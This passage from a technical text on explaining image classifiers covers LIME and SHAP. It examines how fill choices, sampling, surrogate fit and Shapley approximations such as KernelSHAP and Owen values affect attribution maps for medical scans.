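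Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the altered images. When half of each picture was hidden at random, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The prediction often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions bore little relation to the original content. LIME hides about half of the superpixels in a typical copy, so it gathers much of its data under these conditions.

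They then ran LIME with eight different fill colors and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colors. For ResNet-50, the lists of top regions agreed only slightly more than random lists would. They also replaced the top regions with black squares and counted how often the network's prediction changed. LIME's explanation of the network did no better on this test than random regions or an explanation made for a different network. This doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, because the black squares themselves may have affected the predictions enough to hide any real difference.

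Vision transformers can avoid the problem. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and processes each one as a separate item, called a token, so software can hide a region by deleting its tokens instead of painting over it. This requires no fill color, so the maps can't vary with it. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same after tokens were deleted, and that LIME's explanation of it did clearly better than the random one in the removal test. But this method works only for transformers, and only if the regions follow the grid of squares.

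Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out also made LIME's explanation distinguishable from a random one. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its maps don't explain the one a hospital already uses.

These findings all come from photographs and classifiers with 1,000 everyday classes. A chest radiograph classifier has no "maze" class to predict, but the patchwork of hidden regions can still raise or lower its effusion score, and that change would be harder to notice.

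### LIME-G and realistic replacements

Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy, LIME-G, changes LIME only by using a neural inpainter to fill the hidden superpixels. To test its stability, they explained each of 1,000 photographs five times, with 500 new random copies each time, and compared the five maps. They did this for two collections, ImageNet (mostly objects) and Places365 (scenes). The table gives the average rank correlation between maps of the same photograph, where 1 means the same ranking every time.

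| Photographs | Superpixels | LIME, gray fill | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Places365 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Places365 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The proposed explanation is that the classifier often scores images with grayed-out superpixels near zero whichever superpixels are hidden, so the linear model fits mostly chance variation. With realistic fills, the score drops mainly when something important is hidden. Localization error on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 28.1% to 26.6%. Even LIME-G's rankings are far from stable at 150 superpixels, and stability doesn't guarantee that a map is correct.

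Chaves objects that the comparison favored LIME-G because gray fill over roughly rectangular superpixels looks like a jigsaw puzzle with missing pieces. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment, the classifier labeled about 20.5% of LIME's altered copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). The lime package's default fill of mean colors might have done better. In Chaves's own version, LIME-G took six minutes per image, compared with about one minute for simple fills.

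Inpainters also sometimes fill a hidden region with more of the object that is still visible, which would be a serious mistake on a scan. When Agarwal and Nguyen used one to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. One of the inpainters that Chaves tried rebuilt a partly hidden lion instead of erasing it. An inpainter could do the same with a tumor that spans several superpixels, since some of the tumor stays visible in most copies. The replacement would then resemble the original, so the hidden part of the tumor would score near zero.

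In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) ran LIME and SHAP on a classifier that detects tumors in brain MRI. They consider LIME's default fill, the mean color, "not clinically meaningful" and note that it produced altered copies with little variety, probably because brain scans are already uniform. They didn't try other fills for LIME, so their results don't separate the effects of the fill from those of the superpixels, which were generally too large for the anatomy.

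For SHAP, Blake and colleagues hid regions with a 64-by-64-pixel blur on images 256 pixels wide. In a small trial, different blur sizes produced different maps, some of them empty, and no single size was best. They suggest that SHAP's approximate calculation causes the empty maps. A blur that left the tumor recognizable would also produce empty maps.

### Filling a region independently or consistently

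Even a perfectly realistic fill leaves a choice open. Suppose the left lung is visible and hazy, and the software has to fill in the right lung. It could draw the right lung from any patient, or only from patients whose left lung looks like this one. The first approach is called interventional and the second conditional. With $S$ for the coalition, $x_S$ for the visible part of the scan and $r$ for a random reference scan, the two scores are

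$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) \mid r_S = x_S\big]$$

where $r_{\bar S}$ is the part of the reference scan that fills the hidden regions.

Consider a classifier that reads only the left lung and outputs 0.90 if it is hazy and 0.10 if it is clear. Half of all patients have a hazy left lung, half have a hazy right lung, and if one lung is hazy the other is too in 90% of cases. For a patient with haze in both, the scores are:

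| Visible | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lung | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right lung only | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Left lung only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both lungs | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.82 is $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.10$, because a hazy right lung makes a hazy left lung likely. A region's Shapley value is the average change in score when that region is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions can be revealed. With two lungs, there are two orders. Interventional filling gives the left lung +0.40 and the right lung 0. Conditional filling gives the left lung +0.24 and the right lung +0.16, even though the classifier does not use the right lung.

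Both answers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Interventional filling measures how the score responds when someone changes the pixels, but it produces unlikely scans, such as one with a hazy lung beside an unrelated clear one. Conditional filling measures how much an observer can learn from a region about the score the classifier will give. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then assumed that regions vary independently to make the calculation practical.

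Interventional filling, which replaces a hidden region without regard to the visible ones, is usually better for finding shortcuts than conditional filling, which chooses values that are likely given the visible regions. If a classifier uses only a hospital's marker, conditional filling would still attribute some of the prediction to the diseased lung, because the disease predicts the marker. The map would then wrongly suggest that the classifier uses signs of disease.

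Most fills used in practice only approximate either interventional or conditional filling. A constant color does not depend on the visible regions, as in interventional filling, but it is a single value and often an unrealistic one. An inpainter is closer to conditional filling, but it produces one fill where the formula averages over many. Replacing a region with its mean color or a blurred copy approximates neither, because both keep information from the pixels they are supposed to hide.

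Blake and colleagues propose replacing tumors with healthy-looking tissue from a generative model. This would answer a third question, what the score would be if this part of the brain were healthy. A doctor may care more about this question than the other two, but the answer depends on the generator changing only the tumor. A tumor can also displace distant structures, and replacing only the tumor would leave them displaced.

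## How LIME computes a weight for each superpixel

Once someone has chosen the superpixels and the replacement, the rest of LIME is random sampling followed by a linear regression. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the steps for images with the default settings:

1. LIME flips a fair coin for every superpixel and hides the ones that come up tails. It repeats this until it has 1,000 altered copies of the scan.
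2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for copies that have fewer hidden superpixels.
4. It fits the surrogate, which predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels.
5. It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive attributions, usually five of them.

Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. Let $y_i$ be the classifier's score for that copy and $\pi_i$ the copy's weight. With $n$ copies and $d$ superpixels, LIME looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the attributions $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that minimize

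$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

The first term is the surrogate's squared error, in which copies with high weights count more. The second is the ridge penalty, which discourages large attributions and has a default strength of $\lambda = 1$. With 1,000 copies, the penalty shrinks each attribution by less than 1%.

Each surrogate explains one class, so for a radiograph classifier that scores 14 findings, LIME has to fit 14 surrogates, though it can reuse the same altered copies for all of them. Sokol and Flach (2020) object in *LIMEtree* that users must then work out for themselves how the explanations of different classes relate.

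### How local the explanation is

The L in LIME stands for "local". The surrogate is supposed to describe how the classifier behaves near the original scan, and the copies' weights are supposed to ensure this. LIME measures how far a copy is from the original by the cosine distance between the copy's list of ones and zeros and a list of all ones. If a share $t$ of the superpixels is hidden, this distance is $1-\sqrt{1-t}$, and the weight is

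$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance, and its default is 0.25. At that setting, a copy with a quarter of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.87, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden gets 0.14.

Copies close to the original get much higher weights, but LIME almost never draws such copies. With 64 superpixels, about 97% of the copies have between 24 and 40 hidden, and their weights only range from 0.70 down to 0.30. About 1 copy in 26,000 has a quarter or fewer of its superpixels hidden, so a run of 1,000 copies will usually include none. The average number of hidden superpixels per copy is 32 without weights and about 31 when weighted with the default settings.

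In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured the distance in pixel values instead. On ImageNet photographs, the typical distance between a LIME copy and the original was about 0.7 times the size of the original (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Blacking out half of an image would give about the same ratio.

Lowering the bandwidth doesn't make LIME more local, because it only reweights the copies LIME has already drawn. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a copy with 24 hidden superpixels gets about 200 times the weight of one with 40 hidden, so the fit depends on a small number of copies that still have more than a third of the scan hidden. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied LIME for tabular data and also found the bandwidth hard to set. If it is too large, the surrogate is fitted to the classifier's behavior everywhere, and if it is too small,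 the surrogate becomes a constant. They also showed that some bandwidths can reduce an important feature's attribution to zero.

LIME measures a superpixel's average effect across copies of the image in which other superpixels are also hidden, which can differ from the effect of hiding that superpixel alone. Suppose a patient has fluid on both sides of the chest, and each effusion lies in its own superpixel. The classifier outputs 0.88 if either effusion is visible and 0.40 if neither is, and the other 62 superpixels have no effect. Hiding only the left effusion on the full scan leaves the score at 0.88. But in LIME's copies, the right effusion is hidden half of the time, so the score averages 0.64 when the left effusion is hidden, compared with 0.88 when it is visible. The left effusion therefore gets an attribution of about +0.24, and so does the right one. These attributions fairly describe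 how the classifier treats a half-hidden chest, but they don't predict how the score would change if only one effusion were removed from the patient's actual scan.

### What the attributions converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of copies grows, LIME's attributions converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image and the settings. When the bandwidth is very large, all copies count equally, and the limit is the formula given earlier. In the example with two effusions, the mean score is 0.88 with the left one visible and 0.76 over all copies, and twice the difference is again +0.24. The default weights barely change the mix of copies, so this limit is usually a good guide to what LIME computes.

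The fixed values are also linear in the classifier. If a hospital averages the scores of three networks, each superpixel's attribution for the averaged score is the mean of its attributions for the three networks, apart from sampling error. This doesn't carry over from logits to probabilities, because the conversion between them is nonlinear.

For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the bandwidth has no effect at all. The attribution of a superpixel is then the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight for the pixel times the difference between the original and the replacement. Neural networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether a good linear approximation would give similar results. They used the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, averaged along a straight path from the replacement image $r$ to the original image $\xi$. This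 leads to

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in \text{superpixel } j} (\xi_u - r_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(r+\alpha(\xi-r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Each term of the sum is the pixel's integrated gradient, an attribution from a separate explanation method that needs access to the network's slopes.

A test of the approximation compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest on 1,000 images. Overlap was the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number of distinct superpixels across the two lists. On 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On full-size photographs and three large networks, it was between 0.35 and 0.43. Three matches out of five give an overlap of 0.43, and random choices would give about 0.05. For networks of the size that hospitals would use, the methods therefore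 agree more than chance would predict, but only loosely, and the values of the attributions differed more than the rankings. The resemblance disappears for classifiers without smooth slopes, such as random forests, which have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

The approximation requires much less computation, with 20 slope calculations instead of 1,000 classifier runs. But Garreau and Mardaoui didn't test whether it explains the classifier as well as LIME does.

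### How many copies LIME needs

The convergence theorem also gives a number of copies that is enough to bring the attributions within an error $\epsilon$ of their limit, except with a small probability $\eta$. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, it is

$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

Going from 64 to 128 superpixels multiplies this bound by at least $2^7 = 128$. At the default bandwidth, the exponential term alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so the formula is unusable for choosing a sample size. The bound is so large partly because the proof has to cover every possible classifier and limit the errors of all the attributions together. Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee quite poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small.

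A rougher calculation is more useful in practice. If the surrogate typically misses the classifier's scores by $s$, then the random error of one attribution is about

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the example with two effusions, the surrogate's prediction is off by 0.12 for every score, so 1,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.008, which is small compared with 0.24 but not with 0.01. Telling apart two superpixels whose attributions differ by 0.1 would take about 46 copies in principle, but more in practice because a regression with 64 superpixels needs more than 64 copies. A difference of 0.01 would require about 4,600 copies.

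The same calculation shows why smaller superpixels require more copies. If a user splits every superpixel in two and each half gets half of the attribution, keeping the same relative precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as many copies. Telnoff and colleagues saw the general pattern when they varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 on scanned documents. Rankings became more stable with more copies, but stabilized more slowly on images with more regions.

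### Why two runs can give different maps

Because the copies are random, running LIME twice on the same scan gives two different sets of attributions. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a cat for which some superpixels were among the top five supporting the prediction in one run and counted against it in another. On a radiograph, part of the lung could likewise appear as evidence for pneumonia in one run and against it in the next. Fixing the random seed makes the two maps identical, but both then contain the same error.

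Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, point out that random copies may cover too little of the range of possible scores, for instance when nearly all of them score close to zero. The attributions across the whole map are then tiny and nearly equal. They propose stratified sampling, which sets in advance how many copies to draw from each part of the range, such as copies with few or many superpixels hidden, and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

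Researchers have proposed several other ways to deal with instability, the simplest of which is to measure it. In 2020, Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices, which require running LIME several times on the same case. One measures how often the runs select the same features, and the other how often the confidence intervals for each feature's attribution overlap. The indices can show that a map is unreliable, but they do not improve it.

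*S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are enough. When two features are candidates for the same place in the explanation, it checks whether the gap between them is larger than chance would explain, and draws more copies if it isn't. This makes the selection more repeatable, but separating two nearly equal superpixels requires thousands of copies. Tan and colleagues note that computation time increases substantially. Bora and colleagues left S-LIME out of their comparison because it wasn't designed for images.

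BayLIME starts from a prior guess about each attribution and takes a weighted average of that guess and the estimate from the perturbed copies of the image. If the two count equally, the differences between runs shrink by half, because the guess is the same every time. But a wrong guess makes the map consistently wrong. Bora and colleagues tested BayLIME with Grad-CAM maps as the prior guess. Grad-CAM needs access to the classifier's internals, so this version doesn't work on classifiers that hide them. In their tests, BayLIME took about as long as LIME, and both were much less consistent than SLICE.

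In GLIME, Tan and colleagues change how the copies are drawn. They trace LIME's instability to copies whose weights are so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the attributions toward zero. Their formula for LIME's weights bases distance on the number of hidden superpixels instead of using cosine distance. With 20 superpixels and a bandwidth of 0.25, a copy with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. With the default cosine distance, its weight is 0.50, so this problem shouldn't affect the default settings. It would affect a user who switches to Euclidean distance without raising the bandwidth.

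GLIME-Binomial, a version of GLIME, drops the weights and shows each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. It converges to the same attributions as LIME with weights from Tan and colleagues' formula, but with far fewer copies. On 100 photographs, LIME's top 20 superpixels in different runs overlapped by only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400.

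That comparison is hard to interpret because it used a bandwidth of 0.25. At this setting, the formula hides a superpixel about once in 9 million draws, so a set of 400 copies would almost certainly contain only unaltered images. A fit to those images would be perfectly stable but give no information about any superpixel. The results are more convincing at larger bandwidths, where GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer copies than LIME.

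Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels. The noisy copies stay close to the original, and there are no hidden pixels to replace, but the weights measure the classifier's sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of removing a region.

SLICE makes two changes to LIME. It refits the regression on thousands of random resamples of the copies and eliminates any superpixel whose attribution changes sign. It also hides superpixels with a slight blur instead of black, choosing the blur strength that lets the surrogate fit best. Bora and colleagues ran SLICE 20 times on each of 100 photographs with two networks, and the signs and rankings of its attributions were much more consistent than LIME's. The blur contributed more than the elimination step. *Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’* confirmed the gain in consistency and added a third collection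 of photographs.

SLICE takes about four times as long to run as LIME, with 89 seconds per image instead of 19 on one of the networks. SLICE also did better when the researchers removed or restored superpixels in order of importance, but its median advantage over LIME was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The blur is a bigger concern for medical images. It reaches only two pixels in each direction, so the center of a nodule 10 pixels wide wouldn't change, and SLICE could consistently assign the nodule little importance.

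### How well the surrogate fits

LIME explains the surrogate, not the classifier itself. If the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores badly, its attributions may be stable and still say little about the classifier. The usual measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for copy $i$ and $\bar y$ is the weighted mean score. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the mean.

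The surrogate's errors arise because superpixels affect the score in combination, which a sum of separate attributions can't express. They don't come from random noise, since a classifier normally gives the same score each time it runs on the same copy. In the example with two effusions, $R^2$ is 0.67 however many copies LIME draws. The surrogate adds as much for the second effusion as for the first, so it predicts 1.00 for the full scan, where the classifier outputs 0.88.

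Sokol and Flach found the same kind of error on a photograph of a dog that a network labeled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave attributions of 0.4 and 0.3 to the two most important superpixels, which were next to each other. The probability was 77% with only the first visible and the rest filled with their mean colors. Revealing the second raised it to 81%, an increase of 0.04, although its attribution was 0.3.

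Interactions between superpixels also cause much of the instability. If the superpixels' effects added up, the surrogate could match every score, and the attributions would be nearly the same for any large enough set of copies. But the surrogate can fit poorly even when its results are stable. In Telnoff and colleagues' study, LIME with a grid of 16 cells ranked the cells almost identically from run to run, yet its $R^2$ was only 0.51.

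The lime package calculates $R^2$ on the same copies it used for fitting, which overstates how well the surrogate fits. With 100 copies and 64 superpixels, an ordinary regression would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.65 on pure noise. With 1,000 copies, the figure would be 0.06, but it grows with the number of superpixels. Telnoff and colleagues' results seem to include some of this inflation. When they combined their text boxes with grids of 100, 200 and 300 cells, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.27 and then 0.29, while the rankings became less stable.

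The solution is to calculate $R^2$ on a few hundred extra copies left out of the fit. This takes little computation compared with the first 1,000 classifier runs, and without this figure, readers of a study that publishes LIME maps can't tell whether the surrogate resembles the classifier.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, then explained the predictions with LIME, using up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 copies per image. They kept each superpixel visible with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, which makes the copies somewhat closer to the original. The average $R^2$ still ranged only from about 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the network. If they calculated it on the copies used for fitting, correcting for 150 superpixels would lower the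 0.43 to about 0.35.

They hold that the coefficients of a poorly fitting surrogate can't count as an explanation, and they advise caution even with the moderate fits they obtained. The maps alone would have given a reader no reason for caution, because they were similar across ten retrained versions of each network, with an average correlation of about 0.85.

A higher $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that LIME's weights are reliable. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of 60 networks, LIME's surrogate reached an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7. But its maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small patches one at a time, and they concluded that LIME was not a workable substitute for that slower method. Some of the disagreement may come from the different shapes of the hidden regions. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library for explaining classifiers, a surrogate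 can also score well simply because the altered copies are too easy and uniform.

### What a map of the top five superpixels leaves out

LIME computes an attribution for every superpixel, but the usual display shows only the five highest positive ones, and a superpixel with an attribution of +0.40 looks the same as one with +0.02. Superpixels that lowered the score are hidden unless the user chooses to show them in a second color.

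A map that always shows a fixed number of superpixels will also include irrelevant ones when few affect the score. In the example with two effusions, only two of the 64 superpixels affect the score. The other 62 have true attributions of zero, but with 1,000 copies, sampling error would typically give the highest three of them estimates of around +0.015. A top-five map would highlight the two effusions and three irrelevant pieces of the chest, and a radiologist might reasonably wonder why the map highlights those three. A second run would probably highlight three different irrelevant pieces.

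Coloring each superpixel by the size and sign of its attribution would make the difference between +0.24 and +0.015 obvious. Repeating the run a few times would show how much the attributions vary, and leaving out superpixels whose attributions are no larger than that variation would remove most of the irrelevant ones.

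## How SHAP computes and approximates Shapley values on images

LIME's attributions are whatever its regression produces from the copies and weights it uses. Lundberg and Lee instead chose the quantity they wanted first, the Shapley value, and then looked for ways to calculate it. Several programs now do this for images, using methods different enough that two programs can produce quite different maps of the same scan.

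### Dividing a score among regions

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its players. For an image, the players are its regions. The worth of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is the classifier's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible and replacement pixels cover the rest.

Take a scan with two regions, A and B. The classifier's score is 0.1 when neither is visible, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. There are two orders in which to reveal them:

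| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. On its own, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are visible, and each region gets half of it. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* that the same rule holds for larger groups, so whatever a set of players creates beyond what its smaller subsets create is shared equally among its members.

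For $n$ regions, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions and $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. With three regions, it is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when $i$ comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways in which $i$ can come in the middle.

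### What the axioms guarantee

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, null player, symmetry and additivity. Papers often cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP maps, but the axioms guarantee less about a classifier than readers might expect from their names.

By the efficiency property, the attributions add up to the score of the full scan minus the score with every region hidden. That total depends on what replaces the hidden regions. If a radiograph scores 0.88 for effusion and still scores 0.30 when fully blurred, the attributions add up to only 0.58, and the other 0.30 is not assigned to any region.

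Under the null player axiom, a region that never changes the score gets a Shapley value of zero, whichever other regions are visible. A region that the classifier uses can also get zero, for example when adding it raises the score by 0.2 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half.

The symmetry axiom gives equal attributions to two regions that change the score by the same amount in every coalition. Two nodules that look alike to a radiologist can still get different attributions, because they may affect the score differently. Exactly equal effects are rare in a neural network, so the axiom seldom applies to a real scan.

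Additivity means that averaging several networks' scores also averages their attributions, as with LIME.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from slightly different conditions. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency, and their "missingness" concerns parts absent from the original input, which a scan doesn't have. Their third condition, consistency, compares two classifiers on the same image. If a region contributes at least as much to the new classifier's output as to the old one's in every coalition, its attribution must not fall. A radiologist could use this to compare two versions of a network on one scan, but not to compare two patients.

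These conditions don't determine what would happen if someone removed a region from the actual scan. An example from Lundberg and Lee's user study shows this. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is +1. A map would show both symptoms as raising the score, yet curing either one would raise it from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide credit for the score between the symptoms, and their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This suggests that people find SHAP's division fair, but it doesn't show that the division predicts what the model does.

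The proof that Shapley values are unique applies to one game at a time. Merging two superpixels, or filling masked regions with a blur instead of black, creates a new game whose Shapley values satisfy the axioms just as well.

### Why exact values are out of reach

The formula uses the score of every coalition, and $n$ regions form $2^n$ coalitions. Ten regions require 1,024 classifier runs, which takes seconds. Twenty regions require about a million. The 64 superpixels of the radiograph in earlier examples would require $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, or about 585 million years at 1,000 runs per second. If each pixel is treated as a region, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) estimate in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that even a 10 by 10 pixel image would take tens of trillions of years at one nanosecond per run.

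A simple way to approximate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the image regions. For each order, the software reveals the regions one by one and records how much each changes the classifier's score. It then averages each region's changes over all the sampled orders. If a region's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, 400 orders give a standard error of 0.005. With 64 superpixels, that takes about 25,000 classifier runs.

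Czarnecki and colleagues sampled orders to explain a photograph of a bear with 247 SLIC superpixels. They drew 50,000 samples on a supercomputer. Each 1,000 took roughly an hour, mostly spent measuring the interaction between each pair of superpixels. Seven of the ten superpixels with the highest values lay on the bear's shoulders. The researchers attribute this clustering to regions that affect the score jointly and share the credit. A SHAP map that shows only the top few regions can therefore repeat one piece of evidence and omit a weaker, separate one.

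### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP gets more out of each run by fitting one regression for all regions at once. Lundberg and Lee proved that a surrogate like LIME's has Shapley values as its attributions if the regression has no penalty and weights each coalition by

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the surrogate must match those two scores exactly. In the example with A and B, its intercept must be 0.1 and its two attributions must sum to 0.8. Matching the score with only A visible would require an attribution of 0.4 for A, and matching the score with only B visible would require 0.2 for B. These sum to 0.6, which is 0.2 short of the required total. Both coalitions have the same weight, so splitting the shortfall equally between A and B minimizes the squared error. The resulting attributions, 0.5 for A and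 0.3 for B, are the Shapley values.

With 64 superpixels, the coalitions that contain exactly one superpixel have a combined weight of 1, as do the coalitions that omit exactly one. The coalitions of 32 superpixels are far more numerous but have a combined weight of only 0.06. If the software draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, about a fifth of the altered copies show or hide exactly one superpixel, whereas a typical copy in LIME has about half its superpixels hidden.

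The proof assumes that the regression uses every coalition. With a sample of a few thousand, each attribution has a random error, but the attributions still add up to the right total because the regression constrains their sum. A correct total therefore doesn't show that KernelSHAP has used enough copies. Repeating the run is a better check, as it is for LIME.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's efficiency on two decision trees for tabular data, one with 10 input features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling feature orders to reach a similar accuracy, particularly with a penalty that pushes small attributions to zero. Images have more regions and more interactions between them, and the researchers used 50,000 altered copies even for small pictures of handwritten digits.

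Sampling is unnecessary when there are few regions. The CT study by Brioso and colleagues used 1,000 partly hidden scans for about nine whole organs. Nine organs have only 512 coalitions, so an exact calculation would have needed about half as many scans.

### The Partition explainer

The Partition explainer divides the image into a tree of nested rectangles, so it needs no superpixels. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels.

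The tree limits which coalitions the explainer has to consider. When the explainer divides credit within the left half of a radiograph, the right half is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. The results are Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. An Owen value is a Shapley value averaged only over orders that keep each group's members together.

This restriction can change the attribution map. Suppose three regions of a radiograph show the same haze, and the score rises by 0.6 as soon as any one of them is visible. The Shapley value of each is 0.2. If the first cut puts two of the regions in the left half and one in the right half, each half gets 0.3, so the two regions on the left get 0.15 each and the one on the right gets 0.3. All three affect the classifier's score equally, but one looks twice as important as each of the others because of where the cut fell.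 Owen values satisfy symmetry within a group and between whole groups, but not between single regions in different groups.

Owen values also have the advantage that a group always gets the credit it would have had as a single unit, according to SHAP's documentation. Splitting a rectangle further therefore redistributes its attribution without changing the total, so a coarse map and a fine one assign the left lung the same attribution. For a linear model, Owen values and Shapley values are identical.

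Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation as a recursion. Let $T$ be a rectangle that splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, let pixel $i$ lie in $T_1$, and let $Q$ be the part of the image outside $T$ that is visible. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

so the explainer measures $T_1$ once with its other half hidden and once with it visible. Where the splitting stops, every pixel of $T$ gets an equal share of the rectangle's effect, $\big(v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)\big)/|T|$. Unfinished rectangles therefore appear on the map as flat blocks of color.

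Each level of splitting multiplies the number of classifier runs by about four. Dividing a radiograph into 64 rectangles takes 2,730 runs, which is manageable. Dividing it into 1,024 takes about 700,000, and dividing a 320 by 320 radiograph into single pixels would take about 7 billion.

The explainer avoids most of this work by splitting adaptively. The user sets a maximum number of classifier runs, and the explainer keeps splitting the rectangle with the largest attribution so far until it reaches that limit. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* sets the limit at 5,000 runs, which took about six seconds per photograph. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer* sets it at 10,000.

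Even adaptive splitting needs many runs to isolate a small region. Isolating a 10-by-10-pixel nodule on the radiograph takes ten cuts, and the explainer must measure each cut under twice as many conditions as the previous one. This takes 2,046 runs if every split goes toward the nodule and the nodule fits neatly inside one rectangle. With a limit of 500 runs, the nodule's attribution would be spread over a much larger block. The explainer can also miss a region altogether. If a rectangle contains a nodule that raises the score by 0.3 and a pacemaker that lowers it by 0.3, the rectangle's attribution is near zero, and the explainer may never split it further.

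### DeepExplainer and expected gradients

Gradient-based SHAP uses the network's gradients to give every pixel an attribution. The attributions explain why a scan's score differs from the scores of a set of reference images, usually a few dozen scans from the training data. They explain why the scan scored higher than a healthy one if the references are healthy patients, or higher than average if the references are a random selection of patients.

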